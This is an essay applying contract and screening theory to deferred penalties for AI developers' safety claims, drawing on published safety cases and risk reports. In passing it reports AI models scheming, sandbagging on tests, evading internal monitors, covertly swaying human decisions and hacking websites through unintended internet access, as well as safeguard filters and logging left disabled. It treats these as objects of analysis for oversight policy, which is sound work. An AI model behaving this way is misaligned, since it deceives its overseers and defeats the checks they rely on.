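# Whether Deferred Penalties for Failed Safety Claims Can Screen Out AI Developers Who Do Not Understand Their Systems

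## Safety claims, delayed penalties and the idea of a screening contract

A safety claim is a developer's statement that, under stated conditions, an AI system will not cause a specified harm, or that the probability of the harm is below a stated level. Regulators often cannot check such a claim when they receive it, but they can accept it and impose a deferred penalty, which is a loss the developer bears only if the harm later occurs. One argument for deferred penalties is that only developers who understand their systems would risk making such a claim. Economists have studied the same argument for experts in general and have proved that it fails under some conditions.

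Two hypothetical companies each tell a regulator that the chance of their system causing a given disaster in the coming year is below 1 in 1,000. Their documents are equally long and confidently worded. Staff at the first company have worked out how their system could fail and can defend the figure. Staff at the second ran the usual tests, saw nothing alarming and wrote down a number that looked acceptable. The regulator may well find no difference between the documents. Refusing both would keep a well-understood product off the market, while accepting both would mean approving a system on the basis of a guess.

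Governments already face a version of this. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes how SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI systems, leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, because they hold much of the expertise. Government bodies then have to verify what the companies say. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's framework, including no independent verification of safety claims, no requirement for safety evidence before release, and inadequate liability.

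### Safety cases and what a reviewer can see

Developers usually defend a safety claim in a safety case, a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The British nuclear industry introduced the format in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). It spread after a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics objected that fixed design rules gave companies little reason to assess the safety of their systems as a whole.

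*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how safety cases might apply to advanced AI and divides them into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough". In the paper's illustration, a risk is unacceptable if the system has a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives. The evidence supports the arguments, and includes test results and reports from outside experts who tried to make the system misbehave. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, such as who has access to the system and how much further training it may receive before the developer must write a new case. The developer writes the case, somebody else reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides. The reader is supposed to presume that the system is unsafe until the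 argument persuades them otherwise.

This division of labour assumes that developers know more than regulators. Buhl and colleagues recommend safety cases partly because this advantage makes it more efficient to have developers find adequate safety practices themselves. Expertise is concentrated in the companies, which learn about a new system before anyone else. Some of what their engineers know is also tacit, so it is hard to pass on even where the law requires disclosure.

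An external review of a real safety case showed how much information can stay with the developer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. They had no hazard analysis from the developer and no description of the system's boundaries, so they could not tell whether the case covered only the language model or also its tools and long-term memory. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, and they had to supply their own definition of severe harm.

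The reviewers still found weaknesses. DeepMind had argued that an AI system would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to do severe harm. Barrett and colleagues pointed out that the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 after an erroneous software update, with no stealth involved. Outsiders can therefore often spot a bad argument, but finding out what the developer knows is harder. Barrett and colleagues warn policymakers that a safety case does not by itself ensure that the people responsible understand the risks.

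Closer access narrows the gap but does not close it. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reviewed part of a risk report by the developer Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that Anthropic shared an internal review of the report, some results of internal monitoring and details of a staff survey. For an earlier review, METR had also seen passages that Anthropic had removed from a public report. METR had much more information than Barrett's team, but Anthropic still chose what to share.

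Another reason a confident safety case is weak evidence of understanding is that a developer can base one on release tests alone, with little idea of why its system behaves as it does. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers tend to argue that a system is safe because tests at release found nothing dangerous. Aircraft engineers instead point to decisions they made throughout the design, and an engine is not certified merely because the test planes did not crash.

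### From offer to payment

Olszewski and Sandroni (2007), in *Contracts and uncertainty*, studied a decision maker, Alice, who wants to know the probability of an event, and a self-declared expert, Bob, who may know it almost exactly or may know nothing. Alice cannot tell which. She can only write a contract that sets later payments between them based on what Bob announced and what then happened. The model was not about AI, so its proofs apply to a regulator (Alice) and a developer (Bob) only to the extent that its assumptions hold for them.

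In the regulatory version, the regulator makes an offer stating what a developer gains if the regulator accepts its claim (a licence, say) and what it loses if the claim fails. The developer accepts or declines. If it accepts, it makes its claim before anyone has seen how the system performs in use. A waiting period follows, during which a trigger event, the observable event that counts as failure of the claim, may occur. After the waiting period, the developer pays the penalty if a trigger event occurred and otherwise keeps what it gained.

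In practice, a developer may accept the contract and make its safety claim at the same time, as a company does when it files a safety case. The distinction still matters because a developer could reveal something about itself by declining the contract. A screening contract is an offer designed so that one type of party accepts it and another declines. In Olszewski and Sandroni's version, the informed expert accepts and reports truthfully, while the uninformed expert declines. Separation among developers means that those who understand their systems sign and the others decline.

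### Who might sign

A competent assessor is a developer who knows its system's failure probability closely or can find it out. Such knowledge can rest on a record of past performance. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 Space Shuttle Challenger accident, gives an example in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. A range safety officer estimated the reliability of solid-fuel rockets from nearly 2,900 earlier flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and perhaps somewhat below 1 in 100 with special care. These figures are rough, but someone else can inspect their source.

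An uninformed developer does not know the failure probability and cannot find it out. The effect of a penalty depends heavily on whether the developer is aware of this.

A knowing bluffer is a developer that knows it does not understand its system but makes the safety claim anyway. For example, a start-up's engineers might admit among themselves that they cannot predict what their system will do outside the test suite, while its managers file a claim of "below 1 in 1,000" because a competitor did. The managers know they might have to pay the penalty, but they have decided that the licence is worth the risk.

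A sincerely mistaken developer wrongly believes that it understands its system. The loss of a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, is close to a pure example of this kind of mistake. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all fourteen people on board died. Its safety case, finished the year before, had declared it safe. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, recalled in a speech that people had assumed the type was safe because it had flown for 30 years, although the design had exposed fuel to very hot pipes since the 1960s and there was a history of leaks (Haddon-Cave (2013), *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*). According to extracts from his inquiry's report in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than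 £400,000. People can therefore produce a long and expensive document and still miss the main danger. The extracts also describe cynicism as well as incompetence, so perhaps not everyone involved was sincere.

Even after a failure, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a developer was bluffing or believed its safety claim. NASA's management put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it near 1 in 100. Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep NASA's funding, or they may have "sincerely believed it to be true", in which case they had barely been talking to their own engineers. The example also shows that treating "the developer" as a single party can be awkward, since the people who sign an organisation's safety claims may not know the risk even when others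 who work there do.

### Knowing the risk and having a low one

The Shuttle engineers who estimated a 1 in 100 chance of disaster understood their machine far better than the managers did, and they knew it was dangerous. A developer may likewise assess its system well even though the system is unsafe, or have a safe system that it assesses poorly.

This affects what a regulator can learn from a refusal. Suppose the offer requires every signatory to claim a failure probability below 1 in 1,000. The engineers would decline, and ideally so would a developer who has no idea of the probability. The regulator sees two refusals and cannot tell which came from knowledge. If the offer instead lets each developer name its own probability and adjusts the payments accordingly, a competent assessor could sign whatever the risk. The regulator would then learn how dangerous the system is and could still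 forbid its use. Olszewski and Sandroni set the problem up this way, requiring that their informed expert be willing to accept at every possible probability.

A developer can also be right without having shown it. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, but judged the evidence in the company's report inadequate to establish this. Among other things, the survey of staff was too small, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed partly because of later evidence, including its own tests. A correct conclusion is therefore weak evidence of a good assessment, though this doesn't mean that Anthropic was guessing. A waiting period that ends without a trigger event is weak evidence for the same reason, since a lucky guesser and a competent assessor with a safe system both go unpunished.

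### Screening, and two things that resemble it

Car insurance is a familiar example of screening. Suppose an insurer offers two policies. One costs $600 a year and covers all damage. The other costs $200, but the driver pays the first $2,000 of any accident. A careful driver with a 5% chance of one serious accident expects to pay $300 under the cheaper policy ($200 plus 5% of $2,000), and so chooses it. A driver with a 30% chance expects to pay $800 under that policy, and so chooses full cover. The insurer can then tell the two drivers apart by the policies they choose, without asking how well they drive.

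*Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) gives the theory of such menus. In its model, any contracts that separate customers give high-risk buyers full cover and low-risk buyers only partial cover, because full cover at the low-risk price would attract everybody. Low-risk customers thus give up some cover so that the insurer can tell them apart, and high-risk customers gain nothing from this. Similarly, a competent AI developer would have to risk a penalty to distinguish itself from a bluffer.

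Rothschild and Stiglitz remark that what an insurer learns after the sale serves only to "lock the barn after the horse has been stolen". Under a deferred penalty, the developer likewise pays after the disaster, so any screening has to happen earlier, when the developer looks at the terms and decides whether to sign.

Rothschild and Stiglitz assume that customers know their own accident probabilities, and the menu of insurance policies sorts them by how high those probabilities are. But an AI regulator wants to sort developers by whether they know the probability at all. A driver who doesn't know her own risk will still pick a policy, and her choice reveals what she believes about her driving, which may have little to do with how she drives.

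The same penalty can also be used to deter, which means making people take more care, as a speeding fine does. A developer facing a $50 million loss may test for longer or add safeguards, which may make its system safer without telling the regulator any more about which developers understand their systems. Deterrence and screening can overlap if a developer can learn its failure probability by spending more on research, because the threat of a penalty may then lead it to become competent at assessing its system. Olszewski and Sandroni leave this possibility out, since Bob's knowledge is fixed before Alice makes her offer.

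In signalling, unlike screening, the better-informed side moves first. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with asymmetric information* (2001), which announced that year's economics prize, explains that in signalling the better-informed side takes a costly action to convey what it knows, as a job applicant does by getting an education, while in screening the poorly informed side designs the choices. A developer that pays for an outside audit before any regulator has asked for one is therefore signalling, while a regulator that publishes terms and waits to see who signs is screening.

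### Judging an offer whose odds are unknown

Whether a developer signs depends on how it weighs a penalty that may never come. For example, a claim might bring in $2 million if the regulator accepts it and cost $50 million if it fails (these figures are again invented, and ignore delay for now). A developer that knows its claim has a 1 in 100 chance of failing faces what economists call risk, meaning that the outcome is uncertain but the odds are known. Its expected penalty is $500,000, so it expects to gain $1.5 million and signs.

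Under uncertainty, the odds themselves are unknown. An uninformed developer might know only that the failure probability is between zero and 1 in 10, with no reason to favour any figure in that range. It cannot calculate an expected penalty without first deciding how to treat the range.

A cautious developer might use worst-case evaluation, which economists call maxmin, and judge an offer by its lowest expected payoff over all the probabilities it considers possible. Here the worst possibility is a 1 in 10 chance of failure, which makes the expected penalty $5 million and the expected result a loss of $3 million, so an uninformed developer declines. But a competent assessor who knows that its failure probability is 1 in 10 declines for the same reason, so this contract separates the two types only when the competent one has a reasonably safe system. The assumption that developers decide this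 way favors the regulator, because it makes uninformed developers as easy to deter as possible. Olszewski and Sandroni adopted an extreme form of it for that reason, and still proved that no contract in their model separates the informed from the uninformed.

Delay weakens the penalty further. The discount factor is the present value of one unit of money or loss due one period from now. At a discount factor of 0.9 per year, a $50 million penalty that is certain to fall due in a year affects today's decision as much as an immediate penalty of $45 million.

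## What a safety claim must say before a penalty can attach to it

In Olszewski and Sandroni's model, Alice and Bob never argue about whether the event happened, but a regulator and an AI developer easily could. After almost any disaster, a developer who has claimed that "adequate safeguards are in place" can reply that adequate safeguards sometimes fail.

A claim needs seven parts before a regulator can collect a penalty on it: the harm, the probability or threshold, the conditions of use, the period, the trigger event, the method of measuring that event, and the adjudicator who decides whether it occurred. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* advises developers to include most of these, including the exact system version, the deployment context, the period of validity and the evidence that would overturn the conclusion. That advice was meant to let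 outsiders review claims, but a penalty also requires somebody to rule on the outcome.

### Rewriting a vague claim

Real safety claims can be about as vague as "adequate safeguards are in place". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes safeguards meant to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks" of three new models. The company's policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, uses the same phrase to state a condition of release. An internal group of leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs.

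Suppose a developer has safeguards against people using its system for cyberattacks. It must first specify the harm it claims they will prevent: "Our safeguards will prevent anyone from using the system for a cyberattack that costs its victims more than $100 million." Without the figure, the developer could respond to any attack by saying it had meant a more severe one. DeepMind, for instance, has written that society should decide which harms count as severe. For their review of DeepMind's scheming case, Barrett and colleagues set the threshold at losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

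The new sentence expresses certainty, which few competent assessors could offer, so the developer needs to state a probability instead, such as "The chance of such an attack is below 1 in 1,000." A developer that only calls the risk "low" can say after an attack that it never claimed the risk was zero. But honest numbers are hard to produce. In its November 2025 safety report on the model Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse "highly uncertain" because it had so little historical data. Some careful developers might therefore refuse to give a number.

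The claim must also state the conditions under which it holds, which in this example are that version 1 of the system is used through the developer's own online service. Otherwise the developer can blame a failure on a modified copy or a tool that a customer attached. The sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected improvements in the prompts and software around the model, and for further training that uses about a tenth of the original computation. A claim that holds only "while all safeguards are working" excuses too much, because the developer escapes the penalty whenever a safeguard breaks down.

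A safety claim must state the period it covers, such as the calendar year 2027. Without an end date, the developer can argue that an old claim has lapsed, and the regulator never knows when to release the developer from the penalty. The period must also end after the developer signs the claim. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed models deployed as of summer 2025 and was published in late October. A regulator could still punish errors in such a report, but it could not use that summer's events to test a forecast, because they had already happened.

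The event that triggers a penalty may have to differ from the harm, because some harms cannot be observed directly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) defines sabotage as an AI model tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. One of the company's examples is a rise of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. Nobody can observe such a rise, so the penalty would need an observable trigger, such as a model altering the results of safety research. In the cyberattack example, the harm is visible but its cause may not be, so the trigger has to include a finding that the system wrote code used in the attack.

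Both sides must also agree on records and tests before signing, since developers revise them. Three days after Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on its model Claude Mythos Preview, it clarified that its testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. OpenAI (2026) added a note to the system card for its model GPT-6 Astra 19 days after release, saying it had updated some of the alignment evaluations, which test whether the model behaves as intended. Both companies disclosed the changes, and the newer tests may well be better, but a developer that can revise a test after signing can also affect whether it passes.

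Finally, the claim must say who decides whether it has failed. At present, developers largely set and interpret their own thresholds. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, according to a log it keeps (Anthropic, 2026). The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic has since acknowledged that its models may give attackers significant help, but judges that they do not meet the new threshold.

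Anthropic was free to make this change because its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary. The new wording may also track the danger better. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) expects any leading developer whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to modify that threshold. If a penalty had depended on the old wording, Anthropic would have needed somebody else's agreement to change that wording.

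With all seven parts, the invented claim reads:

> The probability is below 1 in 1,000 that, during 2027, anyone uses version 1 of the system, through the company's online service, to carry out a cyberattack that costs its victims more than $100 million. The company will pay $50 million if a panel appointed by the regulator finds that such an attack took place and that the system wrote code used in it. The panel will rely on insurers' loss figures and on service logs, which the company must keep for three years.

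### What one event can refute

Even this version of the claim can be true when the penalty falls due, because a single attack is evidence against the stated probability but does not disprove it. If the real probability is 1 in 2,000, the developer was right to sign, but an attack may still happen and cost it $50 million. The penalty is then like a lost bet, and a competent assessor can calculate its expected cost in advance as $25,000 (1/2,000 of $50 million).

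A single counterexample, however, refutes a claim that allows no exceptions. Developers seldom make such claims about harm, but they do make them about safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the company has added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all use of the model with tools in its external deployment. One unmonitored request of that kind would prove this wrong. To make the claim safely, OpenAI has to know every route by which requests reach the model. That is a form of understanding, although it covers the company's infrastructure and not the model's inner workings.

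Other claims concern a rate, and only repeated observation can refute them. Suppose a developer claims that its system gives a forbidden answer to fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests of a certain kind. An inspector samples 100,000 such requests and imposes the penalty if at least 20 answers are forbidden. If failures are independent, a developer whose true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 would have 10 failures on average and about a 0.35% chance of reaching 20. A developer whose true rate is twice as high would have about a 53% chance. A larger sample would distinguish the two developers more reliably.

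A developer can pass this test by counting failures in its own logs, without knowing why they happen. Its estimate may be badly wrong when users or conditions change. Counting also works only when failures are common enough to appear in the logs. Barrett and colleagues note that systems capable of severe harm typically must be shown to have a failure probability of about one in a billion, and that no known method of testing a system only from the outside can demonstrate this.

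A third type of claim concerns evidence or process, such as "we ran these tests and the model failed them". An inspector can check it against the developer's records the next day, without waiting for a disaster, so statutory penalties for false statements suit it well. Anthropic's original description of its attack on the monitoring system was a claim of this type. But a developer can run every test it lists and report every score correctly, yet not know whether the tests matter. Buhl and colleagues therefore require a safety case to argue that the system is safe enough, and do not accept a list of completed procedures as a substitute.

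### The DeepMind safety case

DeepMind argued that a misaligned model (one pursuing aims its developers did not intend) would need both a basic awareness of its own situation and great stealth to cause severe harm. According to DeepMind, tests showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

The external reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering that breaks a case into claims, arguments and evidence. They first read the case separately to avoid influencing one another. Two of them then checked every element for "defeaters", reasons a step might fail. The team also made its own list of ways the model could do harm and wrote three counter-cases, arguing that DeepMind relied too much on its test results, on human oversight, and on testing the product without examining the organisation behind it. DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and had a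 chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise took little part.

The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support to DeepMind's claim, and two others were weak evidence against it. In one of those two, models could sway human decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). A model that understood its situation but chose not to act on it would have produced the same results as one that did not understand. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the tests moderately supported narrow claims about the tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked these abilities in real use.

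As written, DeepMind's main claim could hardly trigger a penalty. The claim is that a model X in a deployment Y could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned", but DeepMind does not specify the deployment. In the paper's abstract, DeepMind makes the weaker claim that the model is "almost certainly incapable" of such harm. It limited the safety case to immediate successors within four months, but gave no measurable sign that would invalidate it sooner. If Gemini 2.5 Pro secretly caused an indisputable catastrophe, the claim would be false on any reading. After a smaller harm, DeepMind could dispute how severe it was, whether the claim covered that deployment, or what role scheming played.

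Some of the supporting claims are easier to test. DeepMind released its tests, so an outsider with access to the same model could rerun them, and a regulator could penalise a materially wrong score. This would usefully punish careless testing, but it would not show whether DeepMind was right about the danger. An outsider could also disprove a claim that a model *could not* do something by getting the model to do it, before any harm occurs. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, lists a capability level for stealth and situational awareness. If an outside body tested for that level, reaching it could serve as a trigger event.

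Another supporting claim, DeepMind's view that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, had arguably failed before publication. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, costing an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. That exceeds the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Their other main counterexample, Knight Capital's loss of more than $460 million, does not, so whether it counted against an enforceable claim would depend on the threshold chosen.

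The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research. But they also called the case unusually explicit by the standards of the field, so it would be unfair to treat DeepMind as especially evasive.

### Risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI

Company risk reports leave similar gaps.

| Part of the claim | DeepMind's scheming case (2025) | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
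|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | "Severe harm", undefined | Catastrophe, in its plain meaning | Several kinds, with no minimum size |
| Probability | "Could not" or "almost certainly" not | Words from "very low" to "low" | Mostly comparisons with the previous model |
| Conditions | "Internal deployment", undefined | All the company's models, including internal ones | Broad release of GPT-6 Astra |
| Period | Immediate successors within four months | Current risk, with a new report expected every 3–6 months | None |

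In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low". It rated the risk from sabotage and from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new kinds of such weapons low, "with substantial uncertainty". None of these ratings means zero, so even a catastrophe would not strictly contradict them. METR disputed the evidence behind the rating for automated research, but neither side could have named a future event that would settle what "very low" meant.

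In August, Anthropic revised one of its February verdicts because of a lapse in its safeguards, although it had found no clear misuse. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk to models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging that would have flagged suspicious exchanges for review.

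Anthropic later had one of its models search the transcripts. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, but all except 62 came from the company's own teams or from attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still concluded that the risk in February had been low rather than very low, because it had overlooked these platforms in its earlier report.

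A penalty for biological attacks would never have come due here, and a regulator watching only for attacks would have seen none in eleven months. If Anthropic had instead claimed that its filters ran on all traffic, the claim would have been false from the first day, and an inspector could have shown this from the system's settings. A trigger event involving a safeguard can thus expose a mistaken developer even if no disaster occurs.

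Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The company added that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating. The two ratings are so close that a regulator could not reasonably fine a developer for choosing the wrong one.

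OpenAI's claims about GPT-6 Astra are easier to test but show less about whether the model is safe. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the company found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. An outsider with the same tasks could check this, but a model can receive half as many flags as its predecessor and still be dangerous. For cyberattacks, OpenAI requires safeguards that "robustly prevent" malicious use but does not specify what failure rate would be too high.

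OpenAI also disclosed that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instruct it to carry out sabotage. A company has no obligation to remain this candid once its disclosures can cost it money.

### Narrow claims and hidden incidents

A developer that must pay when a trigger event is discovered has a reason to hide it. Suppose the penalty is $50 million and outsiders have a 1 in 10 chance of discovering an event that the developer already knows about. Reporting it costs $50 million, while silence has an expected cost of $5 million. A regulator could add a fine for concealment, but the fine would have to exceed $450 million to make reporting cheaper. If the regulator cut the penalty to $10 million for developers that report themselves, a concealment fine of just over $50 million would be enough. However, a developer that knowingly bluffs could then also count on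 paying only $10 million if the event occurs and it reports promptly.

Fines for concealing problems do nothing about a developer that avoids looking for them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japanese nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. AI companies can miss incidents even without that motive. US Representative Casar's office noted in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest of several incidents during the company's model evaluations went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. According to thezvi, the review found 141,006 cases in which a model had unintended access to the open internet, including three in which it hacked real websites.

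Anthropic voluntarily searched its old transcripts and published what it found. If a penalty had depended on those findings, not searching would have been the cheapest policy. A regulator can respond by making the search part of the claim, so that the developer must keep certain logs, let outsiders sample them, and pay if they are missing. The disabled logging on Anthropic's feedback platforms would then have triggered the penalty by itself.

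Outsiders and employees can also reveal incidents. Anthropic learned from an outside tip in April 2026 that contractors had used stolen access to its models, and its internal policy gives staff ways to report breaches of its safety rules and forbids retaliation. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation can pay for itself by reducing a responsible developer's liability. This is plausible where courts or insurers reward good records. But the same records can also be used to prove a claim false, so a developer with doubts about its system has less reason to keep them voluntarily.

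Precise wording also encourages developers to claim very little. The cyberattack claim above would not cover an attack that cost $90 million, or one that used a stolen copy of the system. Barrett and colleagues found a comparable gap in DeepMind's safety framework, which treated human misuse and model misalignment as separate risks and did not cover the two together. The regulator can respond by writing the claim and licensing only the uses it covers. Any use the claim leaves out then stays forbidden, which fits the presumption that a system is unsafe until someone argues otherwise.

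A list of specific trigger events covers only the harms that somebody thought to include. To cover other harms, a regulator could add a general trigger, such as any incident that kills more than 100 people and in which the system played a substantial part. The developer could then no longer avoid the penalty just because the harm was not listed, but it could dispute what "substantial" means, and a competent assessor would find the risk of signing harder to calculate.

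## Which developers a single delayed penalty turns away

Once a regulator has fixed all seven parts of a claim, a developer needs only three numbers to decide whether to sign. Call the gain from having the claim accepted u, the penalty for a failed claim d, and the probability of failure, as the developer sees it, p. A risk-neutral developer, meaning one that cares only about its average result, signs if

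u ≥ d × p

or, put another way, if p is no higher than u/d. This assumes that the penalty falls due at once and that the developer can pay all of it. Delay and limited funds both make the penalty weaker than the formula suggests.

In the formula, p is the developer's belief about the probability of failure. The true probability determines how often the developer ends up paying, but it affects the decision to sign only if the developer knows it.

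### When the penalty works

Suppose a licence is worth $100 million to each of two developers. (All dollar amounts and probabilities in these examples are invented.) One is a competent assessor that knows its safety claim has a 1% chance of failing. The other is a knowing bluffer that has done no serious analysis and privately guesses 10%. The bluffer's expected penalty exceeds the value of the licence once the penalty is above $1 billion, while the competent assessor's does so only above $10 billion. Any penalty between those amounts therefore separates them. At $5 billion, the competent assessor expects to pay $50 million and signs, while the bluffer expects to pay $500 million and declines.

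The range is wide, which helps a regulator that can only guess at the two probabilities, but it depends on the value of the licence. A penalty of $3 billion separates these two developers if the licence is worth between $30 million and $300 million to both. If it is worth $1 billion to a market leader that believes its risk is 10%, the leader signs, because it expects to pay only $300 million. A start-up that knows its risk is 1% but would earn just $20 million from the licence declines, because it expects to pay $30 million. The regulator could instead set each developer's penalty at 50 times its gain, so that everyone faces the same 2% cut-off. But it would then have to know what the licence is worth to each company, and the companies would have a reason to understate it.

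The penalty must also be larger when the claimed risk is smaller. In the cyberattack example, the company promised a risk below 1 in 1,000 and agreed to pay $50 million if an attack occurred. If the licence had been worth $2 million, the cut-off would have been 4%. A company that privately put the risk at 3%, thirty times the figure in its own claim, could still have expected to profit from signing. To deter every company that disbelieves its own claim of "below 1 in 1,000", the penalty must be at least 1,000 times the gain, or $100 billion for a licence worth $100 million. For the limit that Buhl and colleagues used as an illustration, one in ten million per year, the penalty for the same licence would have to be at least $1 quadrillion, several times the world's annual economic output.

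### Equal risk, unequal understanding

The penalty separated the competent assessor from the bluffer because they estimated the risk differently. If their estimates were the same, the penalty would not separate them, no matter how much their understanding differed.

If one developer has studied its system thoroughly, it may know that the risk of failure is 5%. Another developer that has no idea how its system works may think the risk is equally likely to be zero or 10%, which also averages 5%. With a licence worth $100 million, both sign at any penalty up to $2 billion and decline at any higher one. The expected result of signing is u − dp, where u is the value of the licence, d is the penalty and p is the probability of failure. Because this is linear in p, it depends only on the average of a developer's beliefs about the risk, regardless of how widely they spread.

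Risk aversion among the developers doesn't help either. Each developer sees a 1 in 20 chance of paying the penalty and a 19 in 20 chance of keeping the gain without paying anything. A board's tolerance for risk may affect whether it takes that gamble, but it gives the board no reason to treat the two cases differently.

A penalty can even favour uninformed developers over competent ones. Suppose a competent assessor examines the same kind of system as the uninformed developer and finds that the risk is 10%. At a penalty of $1.5 billion it expects to pay $150 million, so it declines. The uninformed developer, which hasn't looked, expects to pay $75 million and signs, though its system may be equally dangerous. Above $2 billion the uninformed developer declines as well, while a competent assessor that has found no risk still signs, so the penalty again screens developers as the regulator intended.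 A penalty that is too low may therefore let a few bluffers through and also turn away the developers who discovered a problem.

### Bluffers who fear the worst

If an uninformed developer uses worst-case evaluation and considers every probability of failure from zero to 100% possible, it judges the offer as though failure were certain. Signing is then worth the gain minus the penalty, u − d, so the developer declines whenever the penalty exceeds the gain. For a licence worth $100 million, a penalty of $101 million is enough to make it decline.

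Almost every competent assessor would sign at that penalty, since one that knows its risk is 5% expects to pay about $5 million. The offer would then separate developers almost entirely by how well they understand their systems, but it would not screen out dangerous ones. A developer that knew its claim had a 90% chance of failing would expect to pay $90.9 million and would still come out ahead, so the regulator would need another way to keep that developer's system off the market.

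Olszewski and Sandroni give an example in which an informed expert accepts a contract that an uninformed expert turns down because he judges it by its worst expected outcome. Any single probability the uninformed expert announces gives him an expected loss under some of the probabilities he considers possible. The example depends on his having to commit to one announcement, as he must when he makes a fixed claim.

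Regulators shouldn't count on bluffers being this timid. A bluffer that is sure the risk can't exceed 10% declines only when the penalty passes $1 billion, ten times what would deter a bluffer with no idea of the risk. People may also welcome unknown odds when the uncertainty concerns something they feel competent at. Grieco and Hogarth's experiment supported this hypothesis. They were studying why so many people start businesses that fail, and treated the decision to enter a market as a gamble with unknown odds. An AI engineer judging a system that her own team built is in much the same position, although results from a laboratory gamble may not carry over to a decision that could cost a company billions.

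### Sincerely mistaken developers

Worst-case evaluation does not protect against a developer that sees little risk in its own system. Suppose a $100 million licence is at stake, and a sincerely mistaken developer puts its risk at 0.5% when the truth is 10%. It will accept any penalty up to $20 billion. A competent developer that correctly puts its own risk at 1% will accept a penalty only up to $10 billion.

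| Penalty | Competent assessor (knows 1%) | Knowing bluffer (believes 10%) | Sincerely mistaken developer (believes 0.5%, truth 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | signs | signs | signs |
| $5 billion | signs | declines | signs |
| $15 billion | declines | declines | signs |
| $25 billion | declines | declines | declines |

With a $15 billion penalty, the mistaken developer expects to pay $75 million and still make a profit of $25 million, although its true expected penalty is $1.5 billion. The competent assessor expects to pay $150 million and drops out. No penalty, whether in the table or not, could turn away the mistaken developer and keep the competent assessor, because the developers who believe their systems are riskiest drop out first.

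A regulator who raises the penalty to attract only careful developers may therefore get the opposite. Suppose there are equal numbers of each kind of developer and the bluffers' guess of 10% is right. At $500 million, everybody signs, and their average risk is 7%. Raising the penalty to $5 billion removes the bluffers and lowers the average to 5.5%. Raising it to $15 billion also removes the competent assessors, and the average rises to 10%.

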